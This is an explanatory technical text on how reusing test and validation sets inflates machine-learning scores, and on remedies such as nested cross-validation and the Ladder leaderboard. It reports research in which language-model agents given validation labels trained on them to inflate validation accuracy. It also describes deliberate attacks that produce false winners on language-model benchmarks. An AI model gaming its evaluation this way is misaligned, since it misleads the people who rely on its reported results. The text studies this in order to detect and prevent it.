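Tuning on a validation set keeps the reported score unbiased, but it may still pick a poor design. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) studied how often continued tuning leads to a worse model. At any point in a search, the leader is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the current leader's true error minus the lowest true error of any leader up to that point.

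Suppose a search starts with a setting whose true error is 10%. A setting with 8% then becomes the leader, but one with 8.5% replaces it because of a lucky validation score. The overtuning is 0.5 percentage points. To compare different tasks, Schneider and colleagues divide this by the largest improvement any leader made over the first setting, here 2 percentage points, which gives a relative overtuning of 0.25. A value above 1 means the search ended with a worse setting than it started with.

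A reanalysis of the records of seven large tuning studies used separate test data to estimate true error. About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and relative overtuning was below 0.1 in 70%. In about 10% it was above 1, meaning the selected setting was worse than the default or the first one tried.

These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first setting by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, because dividing by such a small gain gives meaningless ratios. The 10% is therefore about 6% of all searches, not counting any excluded searches that ended worse than they began. The rate also varied widely across the seven studies. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the searches and was severe in over 15%.

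Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches on tables of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples to find what causes overtuning. Longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, though the effect levelled off. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 almost halved the odds, and using five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation instead of a single validation split lowered them by more than a third. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but the losses from overtuning were about a quarter smaller.

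## Why has heavy reuse done less harm than theory allows, and when does it do more?

Years of test-set reuse have probably inflated scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by less than half a percentage point, and scores on ImageNet by a few points at most. In theory, someone who scores 1,000 designs on 10,000 test examples and uses those scores to build one more submission can report an accuracy 10 percentage points above the true one. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why ordinary work inflates scores much less, and in 2026 two research groups showed conditions under which reuse does more harm.

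### Designs that depend on earlier scores

The union bound covers k designs that a researcher fixes before seeing any scores. Suppose a researcher tests a 32-layer network, then tries 44 layers if it scores above 93% and 20 layers if it doesn't. A few different test images could have changed which network the researcher tried second. The second design depends on the test images, so the bound no longer covers it.

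The bound holds again if it covers every design the researcher might have tested, but that number is enormous. A score on n images has n + 1 possible values, so a researcher who always reacts to the same scores in the same way could have reached any of (n + 1)^(k−1) designs by the k-th test, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out. The logarithm of that number is about k ln n, so apart from the extra ln n, the guaranteed error grows with √(k/n) instead of √(log k/n). For 1,000 designs and 10,000 images, it rises from 2.3 pp to 68 pp, which makes the guarantee useless.

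In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) began the systematic study of what happens when analysts choose new questions based on earlier answers from the same data. They proved that analysts can still get accurate answers to a number of such questions that grows exponentially with the sample size.

Getting those answers requires a method other than reading off raw scores, such as adding noise so that no single example has much effect on any answer. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) gives improved guarantees for methods of this kind. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reports that, for k designs and n images, noise reduces the worst-case error from √(k/n) to roughly k^(1/4)/√n. With 1,000 designs and 10,000 images, the error falls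 from 0.32 to 0.06, ignoring constants. Under a standard assumption, no fast method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions. Ordinary benchmarks report raw scores without noise, so these methods can't explain why the benchmarks have held up.

### A majority vote of random guessers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that comes close to the worst case and needs no skill at the task. Suppose a test set has 10,000 yes/no labels, half of them yes, and 1,000 programs each guess every label at random. Each program has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The attacker then takes three steps.

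1. Submit all 1,000 sets of answers and note the scores.
2. Reverse every answer of each program that scored below 50%, so that a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%.
3. Let the 1,000 programs vote on each question and submit the majority answers.

After the second step, the average score is 50.4%, because a normally distributed error is on average 0.80 standard errors away from zero. On any one test question, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 16. The majority is right with probability Φ(4/16), or about 60%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The final submission scores about 60% on the test set but is right only half the time on new questions.

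The same calculation for any k and n gives a score of Φ(0.80 √(k/n)). The table compares this with the score from picking the luckiest single program.

| Random programs | Best single score | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough. Each score gives a tiny amount of information about the hidden labels, and the vote adds up these amounts.

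The original attack discards the programs that score below 50% instead of reversing them, which gives about 57% in this example. Feldman and colleagues weight each vote by the program's score, which gives about 62%. Blum and Hardt tried their version on a simulated competition with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. It strongly inflated the public score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

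Mania and colleagues compare this with training many networks and combining the ones that do well on the test set, which is the closest equivalent in normal research. But real networks don't guess at random, and benchmarks usually have more than two classes.

### Networks make similar mistakes

The vote works because each program happens to be right on different questions, but image networks tend to be right and wrong on the same images. Mania and colleagues compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet networks, from AlexNet onwards. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Networks with the same accuracies but independent errors would have done so on only 62%. All 66 networks were right on 27.8% of the images.

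These networks averaged 75.6% accuracy. If two networks with that accuracy agree on 85% of images, their errors have a correlation of 0.59. By the formula m_k σ √(1 − ρ), the expected inflation from picking the best network is then about a third smaller than if the errors were uncorrelated.

Similarity between models also makes the union bound too pessimistic. The bound adds up the probabilities that each score is badly wrong, which overstates the total risk when those errors overlap. If two networks agree on most images and the first one's score is accurate, the second one's score can be far off only because of the few images on which they differ. Large errors therefore mostly happen together, and the sum counts them several times.

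Mania and colleagues calculated how many networks a researcher could score on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within 1 percentage point of the network's true accuracy. The ordinary union bound gives 257,397 networks with an accuracy of 75.6%. Accounting for the 85% agreement between networks gives about four times as many. If some images are easy for every network and the errors on the rest are independent, the number rises to about 100 million. Networks also agree on the harder images, so their errors there aren't really independent, and Mania and colleagues think the true number is probably higher still.

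Designs from a single search are even more alike. Mania and colleagues ran an automatic architecture search on CIFAR-10 and compared 20 randomly chosen networks from it, which had an average accuracy of 96.8%. In pairs of these networks, one was right and the other wrong on only 2.5% of images, compared with the 6.2% expected if their errors were independent. The 20 networks that the search rated highest were just as similar, so the search had not favoured networks with unusual patterns of errors.

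Similarity between networks explains well why Fregonara and colleagues measured little inflation when they picked the best of 30 designs. It explains less well why adaptive reuse does so little harm. Counts of how many networks a test set can support assume that the researcher fixes the networks in advance, and testing four times as many hardly changes the guaranteed error, which depends on the logarithm of their number. For adaptive reuse, Mania and colleagues prove that the error can grow with k^(1/4) instead of √k, where k is the number of networks tested. Their proof requires a fairly small set of representative networks to resemble every network the researcher might have tested, and their experiments don't check whether this holds in real research.

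### Many classes make each score less informative

With two classes, knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, so the attacker can raise the score by reversing a set of answers that scores below chance. With 1,000 classes, a wrong answer still leaves 999 possibilities. Random guessing gets only about 50 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images right, and a score of 57 gives almost no clue about which 57 were right.

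Feldman and colleagues turned this into a bound. With m classes and no prior knowledge of the labels, the inflation that any attack can achieve is at most about the larger of

√(k/(nm)) and k/n,

apart from constants and logarithms. For 1,000 queries on a test set of 10,000 images with ten classes, both are 0.10, compared with 0.32 for √(k/n) in the two-class case. The practical attack in the same paper gains roughly √(k/(nm²)), which is 0.03 here. Another attack can reach the k/n term, but it has to identify the labels that fit all the scores, which generally takes too much computation.

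In simulations with 100,000 random labels, ten times as many classes required roughly 16 to 20 times as many queries to inflate accuracy by the same amount.

A real attacker starts with a good network, so Feldman and colleagues also attacked the ImageNet validation set using a ResNet-50 that was 75.1% accurate. They made 5,200 queries in each of three versions of the attack.

- When the attack used the network's confidence in each class as a starting point, it gained 0.42 pp.
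- When it also left the 40,000 most confident answers alone and attacked only the other 10,000 images, it gained 1.44 pp.
- When it also chose only between the network's two most likely classes for each image, it gained 3.0 pp.

Even the best version of the attack gains far less than the 32 pp that √(k/n) gives for two classes, but about four times the 0.7 pp expected from picking the best of 5,200 equally good networks with independent errors. Feldman and colleagues think well-meaning researchers are unlikely to carry out such elaborate attacks by accident.

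The gain from the last step also shows the limits of this explanation. Once a network has narrowed each image to two candidate classes, the number of classes in the benchmark matters little. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, yet their scores have held up about as well as ImageNet's.

High accuracy offers a related protection. Feldman and colleagues suggest treating n as the number of images whose labels are still uncertain. Suppose a good classifier has already settled 9,000 of the 10,000 labels in the yes/no example. The 1,000 random programs then vote only on the rest and get 78.8% of those right instead of half. That adds 2.9 pp to the total score, compared with 10 pp when every label is uncertain.

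### Reacting only to new records

The attacker in the voting example uses all 1,000 scores, including the bad ones. Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, called the Ladder, that hides most of these scores.

1. Score each new submission on the hidden test labels.
2. If the score beats the best published score by more than a fixed margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it and make it the new best.
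3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

A competitor whose submission fails to set a record learns only that it failed. With a margin of 1 pp, there can be at most about 100 records, so the whole history of the leaderboard consists of when those records occurred and what they were. There are far fewer such histories than lists of 1,000 exact scores, and Blum and Hardt apply the union bound to them. The largest error in the published best score is then at most about

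(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

ignoring constants. For 10,000 examples, this is 0.12 after 1,000 submissions and 0.13 after a million. The cube root makes it worse than √(log k/n), the lowest error that any leaderboard could guarantee, but it barely grows with the number of submissions.

The Ladder makes the voting attack almost useless. Among 1,000 random scores in random order, on average only seven or eight are higher than every earlier score. A vote among just the programs with those scores scores about 52%, hardly more than the best single program. In the simulated competition, the bias under the Ladder was no larger than the luckiest of k random submissions would produce.

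The Ladder also changed the ranking little in an honest competition. When Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking was very close to the original, with only a few swaps among the top ten.

Few benchmarks use the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may behave as if they did. A researcher who uses the test set only to check whether a new design clearly beats the previous best gets the same protection. Zrnic and Hardt proposed a related explanation in 2019, that people make limited use of results they saw long ago.

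It is easier to control what an AI agent sees than to observe how people use scores. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, ran research agents, which are language models that repeatedly edit training code, train a model and check its validation score. The eight tasks included CIFAR-10, ImageNet, sentiment analysis and language modelling. In one experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model had beaten its previous best. On all eight tasks, it did as well on held-out data as an agent that saw the exact scores, or slightly better.

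This restriction also gives a guarantee. The researchers allowed 50 checks and seven improvements, and the first check always counts as an improvement. The other six can fall among the remaining 49 checks in about 14 million ways, so the agent receives at most about 24 bits of information about the validation set. For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 validation images, a union bound over these possibilities gives a margin of 4.7 pp, and a version of the bound that accounts for the high accuracy gives 2.5 pp. Across the five classification tasks, the validation and held-out scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 pp.

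The experiment shows that an agent can make good progress without exact scores, but not that human researchers ignore them. A paper with a results table for 30 variants reveals much more than a list of records.

The Ladder's protection also weakens as the number of participants grows. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts one competitor holds. A hundred research groups that each track their own best score and share what they learn are in a similar position to one competitor with 100 accounts.

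### Comparing designs on the same images

Test-set reuse makes a network's absolute accuracy uncertain sooner than it makes comparisons between networks unreliable. Yadav and Bottou explain this with a paired test. Let n₁₂ be the number of test images that network 1 gets wrong and network 2 gets right, and n₂₁ the number for which the reverse is true. Network 1 is worse, with 95% confidence, if

n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 √(n₁₂ + n₂₁).

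If network 2 correctly classifies every image that network 1 does, plus four more, those four images out of 10,000 are enough to tell the networks apart.

For K comparisons, the factor 1.7 has to increase to keep the chance of any mistake below 5%. Yadav and Bottou give an example with 10,000 digits, on which network 1 makes 200 errors and network 2 makes 170. Only one network is wrong on 50 of the digits, network 1 on 40 and network 2 on ten. The difference of 30 is 4.2 times √50, so the conclusion that network 1 is worse holds even if this is one of 4,545 comparisons. By contrast, after only 50 experiments, the 95% range for network 1's error rate is 2% ± 0.5%, which includes network 2's 1.7%.

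This fits the evidence from fresh test sets, where absolute scores fell but the networks mostly stayed in the same order. The similarity of the networks is also relevant, because the paired test is most sensitive when two networks disagree on few images.

The test doesn't help much with small differences. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks from the architecture search disagree on about 250 of 10,000 images. For a single comparison between them to be reliable, they need to differ by 27 correct answers, or 0.27 pp. If the comparison is one of 1,000, they need to differ by about 0.62 pp, and many published improvements on CIFAR-10 are smaller than that. The correction for multiple comparisons also assumes that the researcher defines all the comparisons in advance, and Yadav and Bottou note that relaxing this assumption takes much more complex statistical theory.

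### Designs with short descriptions

Another way to limit the number of possible designs is to ask how long a description a design needs. A description of b bits can specify at most 2^b designs. Applying the union bound to all of them gives an error of at most

√( (b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, however many times the researcher looked at the test scores. The set of possible descriptions has to be fixed without reference to the test images. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, call the basic result folklore and explain why researchers had mostly ignored it. The obvious descriptions of a network are its weights or its computer code, and these are so long that the bound exceeds 100%.

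Arora and Zhang instead measure how much a researcher would have to tell an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. The description can leave out what a convolution is, which the expert already knows, and the weights, which the expert can train from the training data. Popular networks therefore have fairly short descriptions. For example, a recipe that makes 30 choices with eight options each takes 90 bits. With 95% confidence, test accuracy then overstates true accuracy by at most 5.7 pp on 10,000 images and 2.6 pp on 50,000.

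In their main experiment, Bertran and colleagues tested this idea on the same eight tasks. An agent that could see exact validation scores worked on each task for up to several hundred rounds. Each time it improved its best score, another agent read its notes and summarized the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent received only this summary and the training data, and had to rebuild the model without access to validation scores.

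The rebuilt models matched the originals for 38 of 41 improvements, with summaries of either length. Two of the three failures were among the seven improvements on ImageNet, and the other was among the eight on CIFAR-10. One of the longer CIFAR-10 summaries specifies a small network of a classic type, its layer widths, a dropout rate of 0.5, a learning rate, a weight decay and a batch size. Without any summary, the third agent only matched the first agent's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. For a language model with about 30 unusual settings, a summary of 16 tokens was enough, but one of eight was not.

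A rebuilt model counted as a match even if its score was 5% worse in relative terms, or 4 pp less accurate on CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore rules out large overfitting, but not the few tenths of a point that matter when researchers compare similar designs. The formal bound for the rebuilt models is loose because it treats every string of 32 tokens as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound is about 20 pp for 5,000 images.

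The agents' background knowledge raises another difficulty. The validation images for CIFAR-10 came from the official test set, and the agents had learned about machine learning from text that presumably included many papers reporting results on that test set. If years of test-tuning have favoured certain standard settings, a short summary can name those settings, and its length won't reflect the bias they carry. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that the agents might have memorised parts of the validation data, and suggest testing on datasets newer than the agents.

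### Agents with direct access to the validation data

To see when these protections fail, Bertran and colleagues ran separate experiments in which they gave the agents the validation examples and labels and told them that their only goal was to maximise validation accuracy. For several tasks, they also made overfitting easier. For CIFAR-10, they cut the validation set from 5,000 images to 200 and mislabelled 10% of the training and validation images. For ImageNet, they cut the validation set to 500 images covering 100 classes.

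The agents soon discovered that the best way to raise the validation score was to train on the validation data. Of the 102 improved models they saved, 38 scored more than 10% better, in relative terms, on the validation data than on held-out data. The agents had not inflated the scores like this when they could see only the scores.

Other agents rebuilt the models from 128-token summaries, which exposed the inflation. The rebuilt versions of all 38 inflated models, and of six of the other 64, scored clearly below the original validation scores. Some of this shortfall was inevitable, because the rebuilding agents had no validation data to train on.

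This is a much stronger form of overfitting than test-tuning, but it shows that the protection depends on how much the person or program building the model learns about the labels. A few hundred scores reveal little compared with a folder of labelled test images, which contains every label. The CIFAR-10 test labels and the ImageNet validation labels are public, so only convention keeps researchers and their agents from using them in this way.

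### Leaderboards with several criteria

The Ladder argument assumes a single ranking, so few submissions ever become the best. Many benchmarks now report scores on several tasks, which users weight differently. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can remove most of the protection.

In a simple version of one of their examples, three models are tested on two tasks. The first model has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second 40% and 40%, and the third 90% and 10%. The second model beats the first if the tasks count equally, and the third beats both if only the second task counts. Each model therefore sets a record under some weighting of the tasks, but a leaderboard with only the first task would show no improvement after the first model. The number of models that can set clear records one after another grows exponentially with the number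 of criteria.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how large a test set must be before at least one reporting method can track the best score under every weighting of the criteria. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, this size depends on the number of submissions k and the number of criteria d.

- If d is fixed, the required size grows in proportion to log k, as it does for designs chosen in advance.
- If d is at least some constant times log k, it grows in proportion to √k, as it does when a researcher can ask any adaptive question.

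Increasing the number of submissions k from 1,000 to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32. Hiding the scores and naming only the best model for each weighting doesn't avoid the √k growth in test set size, but restricting the weightings does help. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the test set doesn't have to grow with √k until d is about as large as k.

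To see how large the effect could be on real data, Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. For each benchmark, they chose two existing models and created thousands of "routers", which pick one of the two models at random for each question. No router is a real improvement, but some do well by luck. A final router then took a majority vote among the lucky ones, as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

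They compared two kinds of feedback. In the first, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the second, the attacker saw a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The table shows results from 250 trials per benchmark. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. The score gap is the largest difference in a trial between the best published score and the best held-out score. One trial in ten had a larger gap than the table shows.

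| Benchmark | Reused questions | Score gap, overall records only | Score gap, task scores | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 3.9 pp | 6.4 pp | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 7.2 pp | 10.5 pp | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 2.0 pp | 4.6 pp | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 1,278 | 3.5 pp | 11.9 pp | 61.2% | 100% |

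No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attacker learned much more with task scores. On HELM Capabilities, about 1,000 random routers qualified for feedback in a typical trial, compared with about two when only overall records counted.

Under the stricter feedback, the attacker had so few records that it had almost nothing to vote with, so the false winners came mostly from picking the luckiest of up to 32,768 submissions on a small set of questions. When HELM Capabilities reported only improvements of more than 0.5 pp, the rate of false winners fell sharply to 8.4% with overall scores, but it was still 66.8% with task scores.

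These were deliberate attacks with thousands of random submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem. Real developers don't submit random routers, and their models may be similar enough, or simple enough to describe, to keep the effect small. But companies have commercial reasons to do well on language-model rankings, and some may deliberately tune their models to them.

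The reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle concerns benchmarks with one main score. It doesn't settle whether reuse does more harm when researchers report several scores, as they do with multi-task collections such as VTAB and often with variants of ImageNet. To find out whether this reporting has already produced false progress, researchers would have to trace which task scores influenced later models and check whether the gains on those tasks persist on new data.

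## Which practices keep a reported accuracy trustworthy?

A researcher who chooses a design on a validation split and scores it once on the test set gets an accuracy without selection bias. Most other remedies adapt this procedure to small datasets or make it harder to depart from.

### Validation splits

On MNIST, researchers usually hold out 10,000 of the 60,000 training digits. Goodfellow and colleagues did so in 2013, and the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) uses the same split. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually hold out 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, as Zoph and colleagues did in their architecture search.

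At 95% accuracy, a score on a 5,000-image validation split has a standard error of 0.31 pp. If two designs differ by only 0.1 or 0.2 pp in true accuracy, their validation scores will often rank them in the wrong order. A larger split reduces the noise but leaves fewer images for training. The table shows the expected regret from choosing among 30 designs with accuracies around 95% and independent sampling errors.

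| Validation images | Standard error | Regret if designs differ little (τ = 0.2 pp) | Regret if designs differ a lot (τ = 1 pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.69 pp | 0.29 pp | 0.36 pp |
| 5,000 | 0.31 pp | 0.19 pp | 0.09 pp |
| 10,000 | 0.22 pp | 0.13 pp | 0.05 pp |

Real networks make many of the same mistakes, so the true regret is smaller than this. A split of 5,000 images is enough to find a clearly better design but not to pick the best of several nearly equal ones, and doubling its size helps only a little.

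The selected design's validation accuracy is inflated, by up to 0.63 percentage points when choosing among 30 equally good designs on 5,000 images, so it can't replace a test accuracy.

After choosing a design, the researcher can train it again on all the training data, including the validation images. Otherwise the published CIFAR-10 network has seen 10% fewer images than its rivals. The difficulty is knowing when to stop, because the validation images can no longer show when overfitting begins. One option is to train from scratch for as many passes as worked best before. Goodfellow and colleagues instead continued training the same network:

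1. Train on the first 50,000 digits and find the point where the validation error is lowest.
2. Record the log likelihood of the 50,000 digits at that point, a measure of how much probability the network gives to the correct answers.
3. Continue training on all 60,000 digits until the log likelihood of the 10,000 validation digits reaches the recorded value.

*Piecewise Linear Multilayer Perceptrons and Dropout* (2013) describes the same procedure for a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, which misclassified 94 of the test digits.

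Retraining takes extra computation and leaves no images outside the test set for checking the final network. If the second run goes wrong, the researcher finds out only from the test score, and may be tempted to repeat the run, which amounts to tuning the random seed on the test set. Researchers can avoid this by deciding the number of runs in advance and publishing the average score.

### Nested cross-validation

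With a few hundred images, a validation split and a test set would both be too small to be useful. Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The researcher divides the images into, say, five parts, trains on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring. The average of the five scores is the estimated accuracy.

If the researcher computes this average for 30 designs and publishes the highest, the result is inflated, because the same scores chose the winner. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Stone with first clearly separating cross-validation for choosing a model from cross-validation for assessing one. Nested cross-validation does both, with one loop inside the other:

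1. Divide the data into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. On the remaining four, run an ordinary five-fold cross-validation for each of the 30 designs and pick the best.
3. Train that design on all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each outer part and average the five scores.

Each round may pick a different design, so the average estimates the accuracy of the whole procedure, including tuning. To get a network for use, the researcher runs ordinary cross-validation once more on all the data and trains the winning design on all of it. The estimate alone takes 5 × (30 × 5 + 1) = 755 training runs, compared with 150 for ordinary cross-validation.

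Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, used cross-validation to tune two kinds of classifier on at least 1,000 artificial datasets that imitated gene measurements. Each dataset had 40 samples with 6,000 features, divided into two classes with no real difference between them, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. The lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other. In more than a fifth of the datasets, this estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

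With nested cross-validation, the first classifier's estimated error averaged 54.2%, which is slightly too high. On data with a real difference between the classes, the second classifier's estimated error was 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute the overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40. On the data without a difference, class imbalance probably contributed too. Leaving out one sample leaves its class with 19 members and the other with 20, so the smaller class's average is noisier and tends to lie slightly further from the omitted sample.

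The protection fails if any choice happens outside the loop. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* describes a reanalysis by Ambroise and McLachlan of cancer studies with fewer than 100 samples and thousands of genes. The original researchers had selected genes using all the samples before cross-validating, and got error rates close to zero. On samples held out from the start, the error rates were 15 to 20 percentage points higher. In one case, the faulty procedure gave an error of zero even with scrambled labels. The equivalent mistake with images would be to choose the architecture on the full dataset and tune only the weight decay inside the loop.

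Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that people who only need a good classifier can usually skip the outer loop, although Cawley had earlier documented selection bias with Talbot. They compared ordinary and nested cross-validation on 115 two-class datasets, choosing an algorithm on half of each dataset and checking it on the other half. The two procedures picked the same algorithm in 71% of cases when choosing among the three strongest, and in 62% when choosing among all 12. When the procedures disagreed, the difference in later accuracy was typically smaller than the error in the nested estimate.

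Wainer and Cawley are less confident that this advice applies to deep networks, which have many more settings to tune than the one to three in the algorithms they tested. They also don't extend it to researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. Ordinary cross-validation ranked gradient boosting first of the 12 algorithms, while nested cross-validation ranked it third. Gradient boosting had one more setting than its two closest rivals, and Wainer and Cawley suspect that tuning the extra setting made it look better than it was.

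Nested cross-validation would waste computation on MNIST or CIFAR-10, because researchers can choose a design on one validation split and assess it on the official test set with 31 training runs instead of 755. The extra runs are worthwhile for medical images or other collections of a few hundred pictures, particularly if the paper is about which method is better.

### Developing on a separate dataset

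A researcher who develops a model on one dataset and reports its accuracy on another can fix the design by writing it down, with a date, before scoring any model on the target test set. The note should cover the architecture, regularisation, training length, any adjustment for image size or colour, and the settings still to be tuned on the target. It should also include a commitment to publish the score. Dodge, Card and colleagues mention a similar 2018 recommendation, by Sculley and others, to record all experimental results in a time-stamped document as the research proceeds.

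Writing the design down before testing takes almost no effort, and it stops a researcher from quietly revising the design after a poor score. It does not remove bias introduced earlier, for instance by a training recipe that its inventors tuned on the target dataset's test set.

Before starting, the researcher should also look for images that appear in both datasets, or in both the training and test data of the target dataset. A program can find exact copies by comparing files. Finding crops and recoloured versions takes a slower search, like the one Barz and Denzler ran on CIFAR. It is better to delete the copies from the development or training data than from the test set, because scores on a shortened test set can't be compared with published ones.

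Some settings, such as the learning rate and weight decay, transfer too poorly between datasets to copy. A small joint search over both, on a validation split of the target dataset, recovers most of the accuracy lost by copying them and leaves the test score unbiased. Extending the search to depth and width is also sound, but it amounts to ordinary validation tuning on the target and gives up the saving in computation that was the reason for using another dataset.

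### Equal tuning and the number of designs tried

In a fair comparison, the baseline gets as much tuning as the new method. Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019) show in *Show Your Work* that the amount of tuning can decide which method comes first. They tried 50 random settings each for a simple linear classifier and a convolutional network that graded the sentiment of film reviews. The linear classifier was better on average with fewer than ten settings, and the network was better with more. After all 50, the best validation score was 39.8% for the linear classifier and 40.5% for the network.

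Their remedy is to report a curve instead of a single best score. The curve gives the expected best validation score after n random settings, for every n up to the number B that the researcher tried. It needs no further training. If the B scores in ascending order are v₁ to v_B, the estimate is

E(n) = Σ vᵢ [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ].

The bracket is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the B scores, with repeats allowed. Suppose four settings scored 92.0%, 93.0%, 93.5% and 94.0%. For n = 1 the formula gives their mean, 93.13%. For n = 2 the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which give 93.53%. A reader can then see what score someone who tried fewer settings should have expected.

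*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. In the example with n = 4, the formula gives 93.81%, although the best of the four scores was 94.0%, because a draw with repeats can miss the best one. Averaging the higher score from each of the six distinct pairs removes the bias for n = 2 and gives 93.67% instead of 93.53%. Both versions assume that the researcher chose settings at random, so neither works for tuning by hand. Both also describe validation scores, which overstate accuracy.

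The curve can also show how much tuning an old result probably took. Dodge and colleagues estimated that matching the published score of one question-answering model would take 55 random settings and 18 days on a graphics processor, though the original paper mentioned no such effort. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% gave the number of settings tried, and 8% gave the ranges searched. At least some of the best values were listed in 74% of the papers, which let others copy the design but not judge how much luck contributed to its score.

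When methods were tuned with unequal budgets and nobody can repeat the tuning, a win by the less-tuned method is still informative, because tuning it more would not overturn the result. A win by the more-tuned method may be due entirely to the extra tuning. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison. Years of experience have narrowed the search ranges for popular architectures, and a trial of one method may take ten times as long as a trial of another.

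### Hidden labels and limits on submissions

When organisers keep the test labels on a server, nobody can train on them or inspect individual mistakes. Limiting submissions also helps, mainly against people who use their scores to decide what to submit next. Cutting the limit from 1,000 submissions to 100 removes about two thirds of the accuracy gained by the majority-vote attack, but only about a fifth of the amount by which chance raises the top score among many equally good entries.

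A private leaderboard gives stronger protection, because competitors never see the scores that decide the outcome. Organisers can also publish a score only when it is a clear improvement, as the Ladder does. The winner's private score is still slightly too high, because the organisers pick the highest one. They could remove that bias by scoring the winner again on new images.

Hiding the test labels can lead researchers to both tune and report accuracy on the public validation set, which defeats the purpose of hiding them. This happened with ImageNet, and Fregonara and colleagues found the same practice on GLUE, whose test labels are also withheld. RoBERTa's developers, for example, kept the version of their language model with the highest validation accuracy and reported its score on the same examples. A hidden test set therefore needs a public validation set that researchers use only for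 tuning, and a scoring server that is easy enough to use that they report their final accuracy from it.

When a leaderboard lists only test scores, someone who has rebuilt a published model can check it only by submitting it, which uses up one of the limited evaluations. Comparing the rebuilt model's validation score with the published test score can't confirm the match. On GLUE, the same model's validation and test scores could differ by a full percentage point or more, while the best models differed by about a tenth of a point. Dodge and colleagues recommend that leaderboards show validation scores beside the test scores.

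### Fresh test sets

Dataset creators can prepare for overuse by collecting more test images than they need, dividing them at random, and releasing only some. The withheld images then come from exactly the same source as the released ones, as MNIST's lost digits did by accident. The creators have to pay for extra labelling and keep the withheld images private for years.

Testing on reserved images can reveal large inflation in a reported accuracy, but not small inflation. Suppose a network scores about 94% on both 10,000 released and 10,000 reserved images. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.34 percentage points (pp), so chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 0.66 pp. Reserving more images can reduce this margin only to 0.47 pp, because the noise in the score on the released images remains. Detecting inflation of 0.1 pp in one network would take about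 430,000 images in each set.

If nobody reserved any data, researchers have to collect new images, and small departures from the original procedure can make these harder to classify. The experience with CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 suggests that researchers should use the same source and the same mix of search terms, and should not use classifiers to choose the images. If they match new images to old ones by a noisy measurement, such as the share of workers who accept a picture, they should also measure again with different workers after the matching. Otherwise the winner's curse will affect which images they choose.

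Before blaming a drop in accuracy on overfitting, researchers should score some old models on the new test set, including simple ones with little to tune. If the old models lose as much as the new ones, on a scale that accounts for their different starting accuracies, the new images are probably harder, as with CIFAR-10.1. If the best network of 2018 had scored 94% on CIFAR-10.1 instead of 95.5%, the difference would have been a reason to suspect overfitting.

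A new test set stops being an independent check once people start using its scores to choose designs, so its maintainers should release scores sparingly and record who has used it.

### Disclosing test-tuning

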